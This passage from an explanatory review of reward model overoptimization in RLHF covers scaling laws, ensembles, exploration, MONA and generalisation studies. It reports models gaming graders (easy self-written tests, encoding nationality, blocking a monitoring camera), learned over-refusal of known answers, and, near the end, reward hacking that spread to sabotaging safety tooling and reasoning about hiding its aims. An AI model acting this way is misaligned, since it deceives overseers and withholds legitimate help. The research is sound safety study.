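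They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

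The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and both differ between the two methods. Under best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

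The formulas are empirical, but the best-of-$n$ formula also fitted data collected after Gao and colleagues had chosen it. They chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed reliable for longer. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

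Random noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would rise half as much as the score, so the policy would keep improving. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its score no longer tracks the gold score.

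The gold score also comes from a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall in other settings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar methods degrade in much the same way at higher KL divergences.

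The effect of the number of labels is now clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on what any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL divergence of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across outputs, and $p$ is the share of outputs that could answer a given prompt. The part with $M$ comes from the number of labelled outputs. The comparisons include at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Rewards are independent across outputs in their model, so the labels give no information about unlabelled outputs, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled output, and the best of $N$ normally distributed draws lies at most about $s\sqrt{2\ln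 N}$ above the mean.

If every labelled output is relevant, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousandfold increase in labels therefore raises the maximum gain by only 38%. The formula also implies that optimization should stop at a KL divergence of roughly $\ln(pM)$, since stopping earlier wastes information in the labels and going further risks overoptimization.

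The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The tests used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of outputs, so they are weaker evidence about full reinforcement learning. The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, because a real reward model uses labels on one output to score another. This makes the model useful, but it can also cause the model to extrapolate badly.

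KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing different training set-ups. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

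A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to the quality of the policy it will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, some by reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes. On human-written stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. When the judges were used to train policies, however, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

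One of the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on 83.2% of story pairs, up from 60.0% before its training. The policy trained against it reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against the untrained judge was rated 542. The two groups of judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold evaluator also gave only verdicts, which may have favoured judges that did the same, and a small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. But the policy's rating fell within one run under one evaluator, so these limitations don't explain the fall.

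### Coverage

Coverage measures how well labelled data represent the outputs that a policy will produce. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 outputs of the starting policy, a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, or 60,000 outputs, will contain about six examples of it. A reward model that overrates the behaviour would lose almost no accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source. If training raises the behaviour to half of all outputs, the reward model will overrate half of what the policy writes.

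Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, turn this into a number. In simplified form, their coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max_{P}\ \frac{\big(\text{average error of } \hat{P} \text{ on the target policy's outputs}\big)^2}{\text{average squared error of } \hat{P} \text{ on the labelled outputs}}$$

where $\hat P$ is the fitted model of preferences and the errors are its differences from a candidate truth $P$. The maximum runs over all candidates, so $C$ is large if some possible truth would leave $\hat{P}$ accurate on the labelled data and badly wrong on the new outputs. With $n$ labels, the guaranteed shortfall of their method from the best policy is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. If $C$ is a hundred times larger, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many labels.

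When the labelled outputs come from the starting policy, $C$ can't exceed the largest density ratio between the target policy and the starting policy. That limit is often too large to be useful. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which the average density ratio exceeded $\exp(25)$, about 72 billion, during training. Labelled outputs from a different model may be even less representative. On 15,000 prompts, Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in practice. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had similarly argued that standard RLHF is certain to find the best policy only if the labels cover all possible prompts and responses evenly, and that the number of possible responses grows exponentially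 with their length.

Raising the probability of every token in a 500-token answer by about 5% multiplies the probability of the whole answer by $\exp(25)$, but the answer may still resemble labelled ones in the features that the reward model uses. The coefficient depends on errors rather than on probabilities, so it can stay small despite huge density ratios if the labelled data cover those features well. A huge ratio therefore removes the guarantee, but a developer can't tell from the ratio alone whether the scores are wrong.

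### Pessimism marks down uncertain outputs

One response to poor coverage is to lower an output's score when that score is uncertain. A single reward model provides no measure of this uncertainty, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds and used their disagreement as the measure. It compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

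Suppose that five reward models score two outputs as follows:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | Mean plus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Output B | 6, 5, 4, 1, −1 | 3.0 | −1 | −0.4 | 6.4 |

Averaging favours output B, because two or three generous models outweigh the others. Both pessimistic rules favour output A.

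Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. Under best-of-$n$, the pessimistic rules eliminated overoptimization, while the mean did not. All three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

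Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. If the uncertainty about an output's reward follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta$, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{v}{2\beta}\ \ \text{(pessimistic)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = \mu + \frac{v}{2\beta}\ \ \text{(optimistic)}$$

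The two right-hand columns of the table use $\beta = 1$. The pessimistic score approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exact formula, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, approaches the lowest member's score, but the approximation can fall far below it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation gives output B a score of −31, although no member scored it below −1. A variance estimated from five members also has a typical relative error of about 71%.

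All of this works only if disagreement reflects how wrong the models might be. In the example with three outputs, five reward models trained on the same data would all learn from the same lucky label and overrate output 3. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither type eliminated reward hacking, because some errors were common to all members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that independent errors cancel as an ensemble grows, but the policy converges to the one that suits the members' shared bias. Kohli's nine AI judges also had errors in common.

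A pessimistic penalty can instead depend on how often raters compared an output. In the unlucky case with scores of 1, 0 and 4, suppose the developer subtracts $4/\sqrt{n}$ from the score of an output with $n$ comparisons. Output 1's score falls to 0.87 and output 3's falls to 0, so the policy favours the right output. This correction works only because output 3's original score is finite. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on a similar problem and still saw overoptimization, probably because nothing limited the scores. They also note that uncertainty is difficult to calculate for a neural network and requires a lot of computation.

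Pessimism also has a more basic drawback. If output 3 had been the best, a pessimistic policy would have avoided it, so nobody would have labelled it again.

### Optimism seeks out uncertain outputs to get them labelled

An optimistic method raises the scores of uncertain outputs, so the policy produces more of them and raters can label them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus that is larger for pairs of outputs unlike those in past comparisons. They describe each pair by a vector $\psi$ of features from the language model, and the bonus is

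$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the bonus and the matrix $V$ adds up the features of all earlier comparisons, plus a small constant that keeps it invertible. With a single feature of size 1 and a constant of 1, this reduces to $c/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ comparisons. The bonus starts at $c$ and falls to a tenth of that after 99 labels.

Optimism limits how much reward a wrong choice can lose. Assume that the true reward of every output lies within $b$ of its estimate. The optimistic score, which is the estimate plus $b$, is then never below the true reward. The highest optimistic score is therefore at least the true reward of the best output. The output with that score has a true reward at most $2b$ below it, so choosing that output loses at most $2b$ compared with the best one. Each new label for similar outputs reduces $b$, so large losses can't continue.

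Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the shortfall after a million rounds is about twice that after a thousand. The proof assumes that a label arrives every round, that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the correct reward function is among the candidates.

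If no one labels the uncertain output, the bonus $b$ doesn't shrink. The policy keeps producing that output, and each training step reinforces it because of the bonus, though no one has checked whether the output is good. In the example with three outputs, a bonus of $4/\sqrt{n}$ would raise output 3's inflated score from 4 to 8. Labels would probably correct the error. After ten more comparisons with output 1, the chance that output 3 still had more wins than losses would be about 10%.

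An unreliable label can be just as harmful. Random errors only slow the correction, but suppose output 3 is so persuasive that raters choose it over output 1 in 60% of comparisons. Its estimated score would settle about 0.4 above that of output 1. After a thousand labels, $b$ would be small even though the estimate was wrong, so the true reward would lie outside the range assumed in the proof. More labels from such raters would not correct this. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues made errors of this kind.

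Pessimism is the safer choice when the dataset is fixed, and optimism makes sense when trustworthy labels keep arriving. Ye et al. and Xiong et al. both divide the problem this way.

### New labels from the current policy

A developer can also improve coverage by regularly collecting labels on the current policy's outputs, which doesn't require calculating uncertainty. Outputs that the reward model overrates become common during training, so raters soon see some of them.

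Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each stage of a run. If the run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, the gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$ more than it would with a single reward model. At the distance where the gold score peaks with a single reward model, three stages would about double the gain. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up.

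Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) support the general idea. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization.

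Ye and colleagues also ran three rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In each round they compared an ordinary output with the best of four, retrained the preference model on all the data so far, and restarted from the original policy. The final policy beat the best fixed-data method's policy 78% of the time, but the model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the labels, so this mainly shows that the policy learned that model's preferences. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.4% to 17.7%, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

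New outputs without new labels are not enough to correct a reward model's mistakes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates a reward model on the current policy's outputs with no outside labels. The method discards outputs that score close to the model's expected score for the prompt, then treats those above it as good and those below it as bad. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3, and policies trained with the improved model also did somewhat better. The method can therefore sharpen distinctions that a reward model already makes mostly correctly, but it would treat an overrated output as good and reinforce the mistake.

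### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

Labels are expensive, so it matters which outputs get them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, presents the largest saving in labels so far. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 varied prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and kept another 1,000 prompts for the final evaluation.

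The experiments used simulated raters instead of people to label outputs. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, scored both responses. The simulator then chose between them at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so it sometimes preferred the response with the lower score.

The team compared four ways of using these labels:

- **Offline:** The starting policy produces all the responses. The developer fits a reward model to the labels and then optimizes the policy.
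- **Periodic:** After every 25,600 labels, the developer retrains the reward model and policy from their initial states on all labels so far, and the new policy produces the next responses.
- **Online:** The reward model and policy both change a little after every 64 labels.
- **Information-directed:** Training works as in the online method, but a measure of uncertainty decides which responses the rater compares.

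To measure uncertainty, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks all share the same large language model as their base, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. Each network predicts how likely the rater is to prefer one response to another, and the system sends the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most.

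This rule distinguishes pairs the reward model knows little about from pairs that are close calls. If every member predicts a 50% chance that the first response is better, the variance is zero, and the reward model would learn little from another label. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half was wrong. In one example, where the prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the rule chose the responses "positive" and "Neutral" over a pair that both said the sentiment was positive.

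The ensemble thus affects which pairs get labelled. The report describes no reward bonus for uncertainty, so the policy isn't rewarded for producing outputs that are hard to judge. This avoids the main danger of optimism, since the system immediately gets a label for every pair it selects for uncertainty.

Earlier online training methods collapsed after a certain number of batches, and so did this one until the team changed the policy update. The update for a response is proportional to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to that difference. The policy also stays close to a moving average of its recent weights rather than to the starting policy.

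The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000. At Lambert's price of a dollar per comparison, the labels would cost under $20,000 instead of $200,000, though generating 16 responses per prompt takes additional computing power. The periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one, so part of the improvement came from labelling the current policy's outputs and part from choosing well which outputs to label.

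The report also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, with a million matching a billion offline ones. This projection extends fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 labels the team used, and nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

The tenfold saving is impressive, but the policy was learning a simulator's preferences rather than people's. The same simulator labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies, so any systematic error in it would raise the result. Its random errors were independent, which makes them easy to average out. Human raters share errors, and they may find the most informative pairs unusually hard to judge, since the two responses in these pairs often differ in substance. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex, and suggest that AI assistance could help.

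### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A measure of uncertainty can also determine which model grades an output. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a fast reward model to grade the pairs it was confident about and sent the rest to a slower and more expensive AI judge. At the same cost, this method was significantly more accurate on reward-model benchmarks than sending randomly chosen pairs to the judge, and it also improved the policies they trained.

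Suppose that a reward model is confident about 80% of pairs, and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both groups, sending it the uncertain fifth of pairs raises accuracy to 94%, while sending it a random fifth raises accuracy to only 88.4%.

Two thirds of the remaining errors are pairs on which the reward model was confident and wrong, so they are never referred to the judge. Such pairs may be rare at first, but a policy in training gains most from outputs that score high by mistake. If it finds outputs that the reward model confidently overrates, it will produce them more often, and none will be referred to the judge.

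## Whether behaviour that no one checked is reinforced

A grader can score an output correctly without examining most of it, but the resulting update affects the whole output. Training can also change how a policy answers questions that nobody graded and how it behaves on tasks unlike any in the training set. Simple arithmetic explains much of the effect within a graded output, but the evidence on these new tasks comes from a few experiments that are harder to interpret.

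### Unchecked steps inside a graded output

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so anything that tends to appear in high-scoring outputs becomes more common, whether or not it helped. Suppose a grader rewards half of the outputs to a prompt. An unchecked feature, such as an invented citation, appears in 30% of the rewarded outputs and 10% of the others:

| | Rewarded, advantage +1 | Not rewarded, advantage −1 |
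|---|---|---|
| With the citation | 15% of all outputs | 5% |
| Without it | 35% | 45% |

Let $f$ be 1 for outputs with the citation and 0 for the rest. In the simplest model of training, each step multiplies an output's probability by $1+\eta A$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ a small step size. Advantages average zero, so the citation's share of outputs changes by

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}[fA] = \eta\,\text{Cov}(f, A) = \eta\,(0.15 - 0.05) = 0.10\,\eta$$

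With $\eta = 0.1$, the share rises from 20% to 21% in one step. Invented citations may be more common in long, careful answers, which are also more often right, but the update is the same as if the citations had caused the reward. A feature with negative covariance becomes rarer in the same way, even if it is valuable. If the covariance is zero, the feature's frequency changes only by chance in sampling.

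GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt, so it reinforces an unchecked behaviour only if that behaviour covaries positively with reward among those outputs. If citations are common on easy prompts but equally common in accepted and rejected answers to each prompt, the high scores on easy prompts don't reinforce citing.

In this model the citation's share can't rise above 30%. Training replaces rejected outputs with accepted ones but leaves the mix of accepted outputs unchanged, and once the grader accepts every output, every advantage is zero. Real training can push the share above 30% because updates also favour accepted outputs that are already common, as in Geodesic's toy model.

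*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a similar rule on real training runs. The rule is a replicator equation, borrowed from population genetics, in which a behaviour's log-odds change in proportion to its reward advantage over the alternatives, measured here in standard deviations within a group. Outputs with the citation earn 0.75 on average and the others about 0.44, a gap of 0.625 standard deviations. Multiplying that gap by $0.2 \times 0.8$ again gives 0.10, so the two rules agree. After fitting one constant to a single run, the Beam team predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The equation, with the same constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning, also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

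The covariance rule can fail because a policy can't adjust each output's probability separately. Similarly, animal breeders who select for one trait also change others that share its genes. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a version of the rule that accounts for how strongly the model's weights link different behaviours. On two reasoning tasks, this version predicted that outputs would get longer at the start of training, even though length had a negative covariance with reward within prompts. A developer who measures only an unchecked feature's covariance with reward could therefore be wrong even about whether training will increase or decrease that feature.

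### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A memorised answer is an example of a feature with positive covariance. Suppose that 10% of outputs give a memorised answer without deriving it and are right 90% of the time, while the rest attempt a derivation and are right 40% of the time. The grader accepts 45% of all outputs. The expected advantage is about 0.90 for a memorised answer and about −0.10 for an attempted derivation, so training favours the memorised answer.

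In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers gave many correct answers with unsound reasoning. In one pattern, which they call a miracle step, the solution jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. Probing the models suggested that these jumps were associated with memorised answers. The team then trained with a reward model that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. Miracle steps became 71% less common than after training on final answers alone. On the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems that a model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

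Yue, Chen and colleagues read their trained model's solutions and found that rewarding final answers doesn't eliminate sound reasoning. But they needed only one valid solution per problem among many attempts, so their check gives little evidence of how often the model reasons soundly. A rubric can also miss bad reasoning, and a policy can learn to exploit that.

### Approving each step in advance

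An unchecked step can be more dangerous when it makes a later score easier to earn. Suppose a policy writes tests for a program, then the program itself, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes those tests. If the program passes easy tests 90% of the time and thorough tests only 50% of the time, the policy earns 0.4 more reward on average by writing easy tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that difference to the step in which the policy wrote the tests.

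Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to stop this in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges the action at step $t$ by all the rewards that follow, while MONA uses only the reward at that step and an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ is the approval. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the whole task, without seeing what it later leads to. This lets the overseer consider effects far in the future. The policy still gains nothing from setting up a later reward in a way the overseer didn't endorse.

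The researchers tried this in three settings:

- **Writing tests, then code:** Ordinary training taught a language model to write tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward rose while its programs became less reliable. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests against the task description, and the model didn't learn the trick.
- **Reviewing loan applications:** A model summarised each application without sensitive details such as nationality and then made a decision. The reward for decisions was biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the summary, and MONA largely prevented this.
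- **Moving boxes in a grid world:** A camera was meant to end the task once the agent had delivered one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and deliver more. With MONA it delivered one box, as intended.

In all of these settings, the overseer only had to avoid giving the preparatory step more approval than an honest one. It did not need to recognise the complete trick. If an overseer rates easy tests highly, MONA will reinforce them too, and it does not address unchecked features within a single step.

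The same restriction also makes the policy less capable, because it rules out good plans that the overseer can't appreciate as well as bad ones. A chess player might sacrifice a piece for an advantage that appears ten moves later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such a move from the result of the game, but MONA reinforces it only if the overseer sees its value in advance. How much capability is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. These experiments are small and built around known tricks, so they don't measure the loss on tasks where the best strategies would surprise an expert.

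### Unchecked questions that resemble graded ones

A deployed policy faces many questions that no grader scored during training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study what a policy carries over from training to such questions. Their policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 different ones for testing.

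Rewarding a wrong answer to one question barely affected the policies' answers to other questions. To test this, the researchers built a grader with no pattern for the policy to learn. It applied a scrambling function to the question and answer, and accepted a wrong answer whenever the result fell within a fixed 35% of possible values. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers on the training questions, because the policies had memorised which wrong answers it rewarded. On new questions it accepted only 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

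Correct verdicts on single answers generalised just as poorly. For comparison, the researchers sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and made it abstain on the questions where its answers disagreed most. On a 100-point scale of true reward, policies trained with the complete answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, which is within the margin of error. The researchers estimate that the grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

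A judge's errors about a whole category spread to questions in that category that the model wasn't trained on. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but a judge based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 rejected 11 of the 12 answers. Before training, Llama also correctly named the capitals of 187 other former states that weren't in the training set. After 120 steps, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. It still answered questions about present-day capitals such as Astana.

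The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the threshold for acceptance was above 98%. The researchers had raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They did this because, at its default setting, the judge accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything.

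Changing only the 12 verdicts by hand confirmed that they caused the loss. The researchers copied another judge's rejections on all the other questions and varied how many of the 12 capitals the grader rejected:

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each percentage is the share of the former-state capitals that the policy knew before training. In a separate test, the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Changing the same 12 verdicts there raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%, so a developer can't rely on a less strict grader to avoid the problem.

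A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this either. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different companies but rejected many of the same correct answers, much like Kohli's panel, whose errors were correlated. The policies' refusal rates were also more extreme than their judges' rejection rates. A judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with that judge refused 89% of the questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones.

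### Why a refusal spreads further than a wrong answer

Training changed when the policies answered but left most of their knowledge of the capitals intact. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer to about 95% of the questions it had been refusing.

The answer "Constantinople" can earn a reward on very few questions, whereas "I don't know" earns half a point on every question. GRPO can also give that half-point as much weight as a full reward. In a group with seven rejected answers and one abstention, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so the abstention gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get among seven rejected ones. When this happens on several questions about former states, the policy gets a simple rule that it can apply to new questions.

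The style of an answer can spread for a similar reason. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Such a change in style can improve accuracy. After training with one judge, Llama learned to answer in full sentences, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

The usual summary numbers didn't show the lost category. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, while policies trained with random rejections that led to the same overall abstention rate withheld 26.6. The strict judges had concentrated the refusals in particular categories without increasing the total. Yue and Vance therefore recommend counting, by category, the judge's rejections before training and the policy's refusals afterwards.

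They also tried a method that sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy before training. If at least 20 matched, the policy was rewarded for giving that answer, and otherwise for abstaining. This required no judge and scored only 0.2 points lower on average than training with the answer key. The policies still refused to give 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. The method did worse in one of six settings, where the untrained policy was often confidently wrong and a stricter cut-off was needed. A developer would need some labelled examples to set that cut-off.

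These results may not carry over to long answers, where there is no single reply that earns partial credit everywhere. Both lost categories came from one dataset, and all policies in the main study had 7 or 8 billion parameters. One attempt on a different task, deciding whether to refuse requests, couldn't test whether such a loss would spread because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in categories. A fairly strong KL penalty also kept the policies close to their starting point. Without it, 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions changed.

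### When other prompts suppress a hack

*Wrong the Same Way* works out when false rewards for a response on some prompts outweigh its rejections on others. Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on all prompts, the grader accepts it on a share $u$ of them, and the grader accepts a share $V$ of the policy's outputs overall. Relative to the average reward, the answer gains $1-V$ where the grader accepts it and loses $V$ where the grader rejects it. If the updates carry over equally between prompts, the net push is

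$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

If the grader accepts the answer on 25% of prompts, the push is $0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$ when the policy passes 10% of the time and $-0.35$ when it passes 60% of the time. The hack can therefore spread early in training and recede later, even if the grader doesn't change.

The researchers tested this on 64 multiplication problems with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer at each step. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem constant and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answers. Initially, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted outputs. With GRPO, that proportion fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. The proportion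 switched from falling to rising when about 27% of problems accepted the same wrong answer.

To confirm that shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems on which a wrong answer was accepted then no longer mattered. In the shared network, whether wrong answers spread also depended on the size of each training step. With the largest steps, they spread even when accepted on only one problem.

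When a developer has time to repair only part of a grader, the choice of repair can matter a great deal. The team compared two patches that removed the same number of errors. One targeted a single wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, and the other targeted many different wrong answers that were each accepted on only one problem. True accuracy was 8 points higher with the first patch at the standard step size, and 38 points higher at a larger one. The grader's own scores stayed above 97% with either patch, so they wouldn't have shown which was better.

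This could help explain why studies of reward hacking disagree. Exploiting a gap in one program's test suite helps with only that program, whereas rewriting the test file, as in Countdown-Code, works on every puzzle. But nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those experiments. Also, a shared error in this tiny model is an identical two-digit answer, but real policies can share a way of cheating while producing completely different text.

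### From hacking tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could make a model misbehave in situations with no tests to cheat (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The researchers used synthetic documents or a prompt to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat, such as ending a test program early with a code that signalled success. They then trained the model on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were vulnerable to such tricks.

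IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that the model's scores on the misalignment evaluations rose sharply at the point when it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

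No grader had rewarded the sabotage of safety research, because it wasn't part of the training tasks. The covariance rule applies to features of graded outputs, so it can't directly explain why the sabotage appeared. Training must have produced it by changing weights that affect both cheating and sabotage.

One explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy. In support of this, when the researchers changed the training prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, the model still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. They call this inoculation prompting. What else the model learns when cheating is rewarded therefore depends on how the instructions describe the cheating, as well as on the reward.

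Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest another explanation, that training on hacks teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They also cite evidence that models trained with inoculation prompting can still behave undesirably in new situations. Both explanations could be partly right.

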